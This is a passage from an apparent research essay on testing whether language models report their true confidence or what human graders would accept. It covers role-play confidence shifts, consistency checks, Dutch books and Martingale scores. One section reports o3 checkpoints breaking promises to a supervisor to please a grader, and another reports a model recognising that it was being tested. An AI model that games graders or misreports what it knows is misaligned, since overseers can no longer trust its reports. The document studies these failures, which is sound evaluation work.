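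Longer solutions and more varied answers across repeated samples also indicated difficulty, while token probabilities were a much weaker sign. Difficulty for models correlated only moderately with difficulty for people (0.35 and 0.54 on the two sets), which makes it less likely that the signals merely repeat human opinion about what is hard. But the main signals in Bao and colleagues' study come from models' behavior, not their stated confidence. A model could give different answers to the same problem across samples and still report the confidence that a person would expect.

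### Playing a role and pleasing a grader

Models can express human-like confidence independently of their ability to answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models reported higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet also varied their confidence with the age, race and gender of the person they were playing, while GPT-4o did so much less. The direction of the racial differences is unclear, because the paper reports in one place that models were more confident when playing Asian people and in another that they were less confident.

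The experiment shows that a model can keep the same knowledge and change only the confidence it reports. It doesn't show that models simulate people when nobody asks them to, because these instructions ask for a simulation. A direct translator told to play a layman could reasonably report a layman's confidence. All three models are also now old.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without role-play, on 100 hard factual questions from SimpleQA. When it answered and stated its confidence together, its confidence averaged 87%, but it got 31% right. When they asked separately only how many of the questions it could answer, it estimated 25%, while its actual accuracy was 36%. GPT-4o evidently had information about how hard the questions were that it didn't use when it also had to answer them. The 87% figure may reflect how people usually write when they give an answer, but the experiment doesn't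 test this.

Reinforcement learning could push a model's reports towards whatever its grader rewards. The model produces many responses, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

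| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted completion | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a test about falsifying reports and a smaller one in harmless choices of programming style. When they compared users with OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the difference changed comparatively little during training. So the model hadn't just become more responsive to every authority it read about.

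A model that tries to please a person grading unverifiable answers would behave like a human simulator, reporting what that person would believe. But Højmark and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and most of their tasks were short programming exercises. The evidence that the tendency to please graders grows during training comes from a single run of an older model. Safety training might reduce this tendency, or it might teach the model what a safety grader would approve.

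### Tests that could separate the two reporters

None of these studies used questions on which the model's knowledge and human belief were known to differ. An evaluator can create such questions by controlling what the judge sees. For example, a programmer can add a subtle bug to a program and confirm that expert reviewers miss it. The programmer then knows both the correct answer and, from the reviewers' verdict, what a human simulator would report.

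| Change to the test | Direct translator | Simulator of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives evidence of the bug that the reviewers can't see | Becomes less confident in the program | Doesn't change |
| The reviewers receive a false reassurance that the model can recognise | Doesn't change | Becomes more confident in the program |
| The prompt names a less careful reviewer | Doesn't change | Becomes more confident in the program |

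The third change is the easiest to make, but a model may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 did so when a prompt set users against graders, and that it sided with the users. They put the information into training documents partly to avoid this problem. An evaluator could adapt their method to study confidence by training two copies of a model on the same evidence that a claim is false. One copy would also learn that a grader's answer key wrongly marks the claim as true, and the other that the key correctly marks it as false. If the first copy reported much higher confidence in the claim, its reports would be following the key. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because models trained this way sometimes fail to use what they have learned.

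Questions on which people are confidently wrong can be a misleading test of whether a model reports what it knows or what people would believe. Many famous misconceptions cannot separate the two, because a model will have read the corrections and will also have learned that educated people accept them. Choosing recent expert mistakes creates a different problem. Suppose experts are 80% confident in each of 100 claims, and 80 of the claims are true. A model with no better information should also report 80% for every claim. If an evaluator keeps only the 20 false claims, the model appears to have copied the experts' errors, although its confidence was perfectly calibrated across all 100 claims.

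A fair test would keep all 100 claims and check whether the model gave lower confidence to the 20 false ones. If it did, it had information the experts lacked and was reporting at least some of it. If it didn't, it may have lacked the information or failed to report it. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs other evidence of what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for cases where a model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. For example, a model might report 95% confidence that a program is correct but also correctly predict that it will crash on a particular input. Probes and consistency checks could provide more evidence.

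A model that passes could still be simulating someone better informed than the reviewers, such as the programmer. Each such test only rules out that the model is simulating a particular group of people, and nobody can label a bug that no human could find. Passing progressively harder versions would still be encouraging, because a model that reports bugs missed by reviewers, then by specialists, then by specialists with AI assistance would have to be simulating an increasingly capable judge. Its confidence would then be useful on more questions.

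### An honest mistake about matrix multiplication

A confident mistake can be an honest one, as the history of matrix multiplication shows. The usual way to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps, but other methods take fewer. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of $n$ that describes how the number of steps grows for the best possible method when the tables are very large. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Over several decades, researchers lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2.

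Andreas Maier describes what happened next in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. The method alone did not rule out a true value of 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent 9/4, and formalized that value in the proof-checking software Lean.

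Suppose a model had thought in 2025 that 2 was as likely as not, before taking expert opinion into account. Experts might have an 80% chance of favouring 2 if it was the true value, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Their agreement should then have raised the model's confidence to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\%.$$

A direct translator would report 73%, using expert opinion as evidence about mathematics, just as it might use the long decline in the best known exponent. A human simulator could report the same number because it expected mathematicians to accept the claim. The 2026 proof that the claim was false can't show which kind of reporter produced the 73%. One wrong answer at 73% isn't evidence of poor calibration either. A report of 99% would be harder to justify, unless the model had much stronger evidence than expert opinion and the exponent's decline.

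Reporting the correct exponent after finding the proof wouldn't distinguish the two reporters either. Mathematicians can check the proof, so a human simulator would predict that they'd accept 9/4 and would report it too. The reporters would give different answers if the model had strong evidence that people couldn't check or understand, such as a pattern across millions of calculations that it couldn't explain. A direct translator would then report lower confidence in 2, while a human simulator would still report confidence near the experts' level.

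### Scientist AI

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train AI models to distinguish what is true from what people believe. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

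Developers would first rewrite the training data to present most text as a record of what someone communicated. A sentence in a 2015 paper about the matrix exponent would become "Author A wrote in 2015 that the exponent is 2". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would be stated as facts. Next, a component called the Explainer would propose unobserved statements that could explain these records. For every record that "someone wrote X", the Explainer would have to include "X is true" as a possible explanation.

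Another component, the Predictor, would estimate the probability of each statement. Its training would move these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and all the data. The training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions. A user could then ask for the probability that X is true, rather than the probability that an expert would write X.

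Suppose twenty papers state that an exponent is 2, and each statement is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the authors reached their views independently, the evidence multiplies, and even odds become $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. If all twenty repeat one argument, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. An ordinary language model trained to continue these papers learns mainly that "2" tends to come next. Scientist AI is meant to infer why the authors wrote it, but its confidence would still be far too high if it mistook twenty copies of one argument for twenty independent ones.

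A more basic objection is that the wording "X is true" doesn't guarantee that the Predictor will treat the statement as a claim about truth. The Predictor could be a human simulator that uses the vocabulary of a direct translator, giving "X is true" the probability that well-informed people believe X. Their belief would also explain why people write X, perhaps more directly than the truth of X would.

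Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain more than beliefs do. A single fact about the climate, for example, can account for thermometer readings, satellite images and the statements of scientists in many countries. The Predictor would also learn how plain facts behave from the measurements and proofs in the data, and the structure of language should help it apply the distinction between facts and beliefs to new subjects. They present these claims as assumptions that researchers still need to test.

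The assumptions seem most plausible where the data include measurements as well as opinions. For many unverifiable questions, the data would be almost entirely what people have written, which their beliefs explain very well. The design would then depend on the Predictor applying to these questions the meaning of "true" it learned from subjects where facts are available. This is the same step from checkable to uncheckable questions that the design was supposed to make safer.

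Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival groups. The impossibility result covers only methods that don't favour truth over belief as an explanation, so Scientist AI could escape it if its training really did favour truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved how to elicit what a model knows. Some of the Predictor's internal information might never appear in the statements it evaluates.

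The proposal is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues list what the data-rewriting step must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Their arguments for accuracy assume very large amounts of computing power. They use "honest" to mean faithful to the data and the starting assumptions, so an honest Scientist AI could have been confident in 2025 that the exponent was 2.

Before building the full system, developers could test whether the Predictor learns to separate truth from belief. They could take questions with known answers and remove from the training data every measurement and proof that settles them, leaving only what people had written. If the Predictor's confidence in "X is true" remained calibrated, and fell below the writers' confidence where they were mistaken, that would be evidence that it had learned to do so. Some questions would have to come from subjects with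 no measurements at all in the training data, because those most resemble the questions nobody can check.

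## Can contradictions among a model's answers expose bad confidence?

Contradictions can reveal some mistakes in a model's confidence even when nobody knows the correct answers, because correct answers to related questions must be consistent. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of these probabilities is wrong, and we can tell before the tournament starts.

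A test of this kind is a consistency check. Fluri and colleagues describe its general form. An evaluator picks questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a known relation $R$, which guarantees that their correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ obey a rule $S$:

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies S(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

If the model's answers break the rule, they can't all be correct. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether several are. It also assumes that each question has a correct answer, but some moral or vague questions may not have one.

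To spot a contradiction, an evaluator has to understand how the questions are related, but not how to answer them. The same check works for decisions as well as probabilities. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 criminal suspects, then changed the suspects' records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse. People disagree about who should get bail, but few would argue that a worse record should help a suspect get it.

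Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model passes if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 60% chance of getting through the group stage, but it also passes if it gives 5% and 99%.

### Contradictions in superhuman chess

Chess provided an early test on a system far better than people. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Even a beginner who can't judge a rating knows that if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, turning the board around doesn't change who is winning.

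The table shows how often Leela's rating changed when it should have stayed the same, after allowing for whose turn it was.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
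| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some exposed serious mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White go for checkmate.

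Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of Leela's contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the largest contradictions. A program that repeatedly combined and altered the most contradictory boards found up to nine times as many large ones. Stockfish, a chess program with a different design, also contradicted itself on every type of consistency check.

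A program's estimates can also be consistent but wrong. In the Go games that KataGo lost to an attacker, its confidence collapsed suddenly at the end, and comparing its estimates for successive positions would have flagged the collapse. But for many moves before that, its estimates agreed with one another and were all wrong.

### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

For probabilities, a betting argument gives a complete test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed models a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers. One set of answers included these three, where $z$ is the return divided by the standard deviation of the past returns:

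| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| $z$ is at least −1 but below 0 | 40.00% |
| $z$ is at least 0 but below 1 | 38.33% |
| $z$ is at least −1 but below 1 | 81.67% |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 78.33%. A bettor can profit from the difference by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor buys the first two tickets for $0.7833 together and sells the third for $0.8167, which leaves $0.0334. If $z$ falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on the ticket sold. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the $0.0334 either way.

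Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and $I_i(\omega)$ equal to 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_i b_i \bigl(I_i(\omega) - p_i\bigr).$$

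In the example, the stakes add up to $3, so the guaranteed profit is $0.0334/3, or about $0.0111 per dollar staked. The smallest evenly spread adjustment that would remove the contradiction is the same size. It raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third by 1.11 percentage points each.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the value of "if and only if". A list of hand-picked rules can miss a contradiction, but if no Dutch book can guarantee a profit, no other coherence test can find a contradiction in the same answers.

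The test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it can be used on forecasts at any horizon. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, and the guaranteed profit averaged between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar staked.

The results depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. In the main experiment, the guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 0.002 per dollar. Irrelevant notes in the prompt could raise it about tenfold. The largest increases came from saying that the user felt optimistic, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Even mentioning the user's morning coffee had a measurable effect. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock together, the contradictions almost vanished. An evaluator looking for contradictions should ask the questions separately,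 because a model that sees them all can make its answers consistent.

Andrews proposes similar tests for choices. Suppose a model with a shopping budget picks basket A when it could have afforded basket B. Prices then change, and it picks B although A would have cost less. No stable set of preferences explains both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some set of preferences fits the data if and only if the choices contain no such cycles. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, better than people in comparable experiments, though the choices involved only two goods.

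A third test uses a model's investments in assets that pay off only if certain events happen. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one way of valuing money could explain all of those investments. Andrews found no published use of this test on language models. It would be useful for studying confidence because a model's probabilities can be consistent with one another but not with its behaviour. The Qwen2.5 models that reported high confidence and then chose to pass showed this mismatch.

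### Measuring contradictions between forecasts

Guaranteed profit per dollar is the same for all gaps of the same size. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the total is ten points too high. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is ten points too low, and the guaranteed profit is the same. But a ten-point error matters more near 0% or 100%, where it can make a remote possibility look like a serious one.

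Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different betting game that takes this into account. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from $p$ to $r$ earns $\ln(r/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\bigl((1-r)/(1-p)\bigr)$ if it doesn't. Now suppose the forecaster gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, and the bettor moves these to $r$ and $1-r$. The bettor's total earnings are

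$$\ln\frac{r^2}{p(1-q)} \;\text{ if the event happens, and }\; \ln\frac{(1-r)^2}{(1-p)q} \;\text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The guaranteed profit is highest when these are equal, which gives

$$V = -2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\Bigr).$$

This is zero when $p + q = 1$. For 50% and 60% it is 0.010, and for 89% and 1% it is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure. For the 50% and 60% forecasts, the bettor's best choice of $r$ is about 45%, so the calculation could also help repair the forecasts.

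The same metric applies to ten rules. One is that the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens must equal the probability of both A and B. Another is that an event can't be more likely than anything it implies.

They also built a benchmark of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o, the only model they tested on it, failed 49% of the checks on opposites and 66% of those on conditional probabilities, but only 7% of those on implications. Once the questions resolve, the benchmark could also show whether coherent forecasters were more accurate over several years, but only if someone has saved forecasts from several models before the answers were known.

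### Do more coherent models give more accurate forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of AI forecasters' contradictions with their accuracy on questions that had already resolved. The forecasters were built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and other models of that time. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters with larger contradictions always had proportionally worse Brier scores.

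| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Probability of two events together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rules about conditional probability predicted accuracy best, perhaps partly because those rules are harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including those on rewordings and opposites. It fails the conditional check because its answers imply a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both events happen, but it answers 50%.

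Part of the correlation may also reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The combined coherence score correlated only slightly more strongly. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited range of forecasters, and they left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

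Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in newer models. They ranked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by coherence and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A model could therefore be far more coherent than another and only slightly more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent even though it is much less capable than several of the others, so general ability doesn't explain the whole pattern.

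Some of the models may have been trained on the stock returns. If a model had memorized a return, its answers about it would be perfectly coherent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation. The Brier scores show no sign that any model memorized many returns. The ranking might also differ on other subjects, since all the questions concerned stocks.

These correlations can help a user choose between models when the correct answers are unavailable. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination. They also don't identify which of a model's answers to doubt.

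### Does a contradiction point to a bad answer?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked for this within individual models, using puzzles with exact answers. In one puzzle, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Some newspapers are careful and others are careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. The correct probability that one paper, the Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. If it is careful, the chance that the plant will close is 11.4%, and if it is careless, the chance is 37.4%. The overall chance must therefore be

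$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

This is the law of total probability. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session, then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the figure implied by its other answers. The training proposed for Scientist AI would penalise such disagreements, but none of the seven models Potash tested had received it.

The best models were quite coherent. The two figures differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models nearly always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 100%. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 11% of the pairs that Fluri and colleagues tested. Simple checks may therefore no longer reveal many contradictions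 in leading models, at least on short, well-defined puzzles.

Larger contradictions went with larger errors. Within each model, the correlation between gap size and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was large (equivalent to more than about 12 percentage points near 50%), the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was very small.

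Part of this relationship is mechanical, as Potash points out. Two estimates of the same number can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, this alone would produce a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5. The test still finds real errors, but only those that the two estimates don't share. If a model relies too heavily on the Gazette in all of its answers, they can be perfectly consistent with one another and all be wrong.

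A contradiction also doesn't show which figure to believe. In large contradictions, the figure implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Someone with an unverifiable question could only assume that the model's pattern held for that question too.

Some contradictions are noise. Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to see which gaps persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. More of Gemini's gap remained. Longer reasoning made no clear difference for any model when the question stayed the same.

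The method can be applied to forecasts such as the 1% chance that FutureSearch's system gave to a US–China treaty slowing down AI. Suppose, in separate sessions, the system gave a 20% chance that the US would propose such a treaty, a 40% chance that China would agree if it did, and a 50% chance that they would then find a workable way to enforce it. These imply a chance of at least

$$0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 4\%.$$

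The system would have contradicted itself, and a funder who cares about the difference between 1% and 4% would know to examine the reasoning behind all four numbers. If the separate answers had implied 1%, the funder would have learned only that the system's numbers were consistent with each other.

### Does removing contradictions improve accuracy?

In one sense, removing a contradiction always helps. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to make both 45%. Here are the squared errors of the two forecasts, added together:

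| Result | Original forecasts | Both changed to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Any other result | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The total squared error falls whatever happens, because moving a set of contradictory probabilities to the nearest coherent set always moves it closer to every possible outcome. But only the total is guaranteed to fall, and an individual forecast can get worse. If the candidate loses, the first forecast's squared error rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about the true probabilities. If those were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair made it wrong.

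Someone who asks a question usually cares about that question, not about the total for a group of related ones. This may be one reason why a repair method that Paleka and colleagues tested didn't work. Their program generated a question related to the original, had GPT-4o mini answer both, used the betting calculation to make the answers consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the repair but didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

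Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a model to revise forecasts. GPT-5.1, which could search the web, made the original forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones, such as the opposite question and versions with higher or lower thresholds. GPT-5.1 answered each separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and reasons and produced new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy on questions that had resolved, penalised contradictions, and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts.

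The table shows how this method and several alternatives changed the original forecasts on 1,587 later questions. A fall in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that don't add up | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
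| Trained on ten answers to the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove contradictions | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The first two rows suggest that coherence didn't cause the gain in accuracy. Without the penalty for contradictions, the trained model was just as accurate, within the margin of error. It also did about as well when it read ten separate answers to one question instead of answers to related questions. Removing the reasons made the biggest difference, eliminating most of the gain. The penalty was still useful because it removed most of the contradictions without a measurable loss of accuracy.

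GPT-5.1's results also show that removing contradictions doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When the model saw only the forecasts and the rules they had to obey, it removed every contradiction but became less accurate. Its Brier score improved by 5.8% when it also saw the reasons and wasn't told to remove contradictions, even though most of them remained.

Making a model more coherent by improving its accuracy seems easier than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although the training didn't target them. This would explain why coherent models tend to be accurate even though making a model more coherent often does little for its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' method also learned from outcomes, so using it on forecasts for 2060 would mean assuming that what it learned from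 questions resolved within months still applies.

### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster's probabilities can be perfectly coherent even if the forecaster knows nothing. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are all 0% or 100%, and they are consistent with one another, so no bettor can construct a Dutch book against them. A less extreme forecaster could also be coherent by inventing a set of probabilities for the basic outcomes and calculating every other answer from those.

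A coherence check therefore can't distinguish between the two imaginary models that gave 80% confidence to uncheckable answers but were right at different rates. Both could give the opposite of each answer a 20% chance and pass. A failed check can prove that something is wrong, because no possible set of correct answers would fit the model's probabilities, but a passed check doesn't show how often the model is right.

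Consistency checks can catch some human simulators, which report the chance that a human judge would accept a claim. If the judge considers a claim and its opposite separately, accepting true claims with probability $s$ and false ones with probability $f$, the simulator's two reports add up to $s + f$. Here are its reports when the claim has a 30% chance of being true:

| Judge | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Report on the claim | Report on its opposite | Total |
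|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can check the answer | 100% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Too ready to accept claims | 90% | 20% | 41% | 69% | 110% |
| Accepts most claims, true or false | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 140% |
| Makes both kinds of mistake equally | 80% | 20% | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The check exposes the simulator in the second and third rows, where the judge is too willing to say yes. It fails to expose the simulator in the last two rows, even though the fourth judge's mistakes distort the simulator's reports and the fifth judge's guesses make them useless. A simulator of a careful expert with a coherent but mistaken theory would also pass, no matter how many related questions the evaluator asked.

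Passing the checks is less informative when a model has been trained to pass them. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train language models for consistency across related questions, which ordinary training on one question at a time neglects. They would combine this with training on known answers, because a model can satisfy many consistency rules trivially, for example by always giving the same answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

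Improving on one consistency check may not help a model with others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but those between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those involving conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. An evaluator who tested only opposites would have thought the forecasts had become much more reliable.

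Paleka and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks keep some of the checks secret to make them harder to game, and that a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. Before trusting a forecast that no one can check, a user could run such a search on related questions, with each question in a new session. A large contradiction would be a good reason to trust the forecast less. If a long search found none, the user would still need evidence from outside the model's answers that its probabilities were close to the truth.

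## Can changes of mind or other models' answers stand in for the truth?

A consistency check compares answers that a model gives at the same time. Evaluators can also track how a model's confidence in one claim changes as it reasons or learns more, or compare its answers with those of other models. Neither method needs an answer key, and each can expose some unreliable confidence estimates. But they can miss a mistake that the model never revises or that all the models share.

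### Why a rational forecaster can't expect to become more confident

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a long proof is valid and is about to check one doubtful step. It gives a 75% chance that the step will hold, which would raise its confidence to 90%, and a 25% chance that the step will fail, which would lower it to 10%. On average, its confidence after the check will be

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.70,$$

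the same as before. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If $b_0$ is a rational forecaster's probability now and $b_1$ is its probability later, then

$$\mathbb{E}[b_1 \mid b_0] = b_0.$$

A forecaster that expected its later estimates to average 80% would already have reason to give 80%. A change in one direction can still be more likely, as in the example, but then a large, unlikely fall has to offset the small, likely rise.

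The property also limits how much a forecast should move. The squared changes in a rational forecaster's probability add up, on average, to at most $b_0(1-b_0)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If a forecast swings from 50% to 80% and back twice, its squared changes add up to $4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.36$, yet it ends where it started. This could happen once by chance, but a forecaster who did it often would be overreacting to news.

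### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. For each of many questions, they recorded an earlier and a later probability and fitted the line

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}} + \text{error}.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to zero for a rational forecaster. A positive score means probabilities that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

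They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper acceptance.

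Each of these scores describes a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. If every step pushed confidence away from 50% at the same rate, 80% confidence in a claim would rise to about 86% after five steps at the forecasting rate, and to 99% at the r/ChangeMyView rate. Telling the models to question their first opinion made little difference overall. Debate did better, at least in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores clearly differed from zero.

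In forecasting, accuracy was worse when scores were further from zero. Combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, and those with a score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish this link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The evidence that the score can stand in for accuracy therefore comes only from forecasting.

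A positive score also doesn't show that the reasoning is at fault. If a model starts at 60% on a set of claims and correctly settles on 90%, its changes are predictable, but the error is in the starting estimate. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and give a probability after each step, so the numbers measure a reader's confidence, not the model's own. GPT-4o saw the whole chain at once and was told to use only the steps so far. If later steps influenced its earlier ratings anyway, that alone could produce a positive score.

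The opposite result is even less conclusive. A model that never changes its mind scores exactly zero, however wrong it is.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

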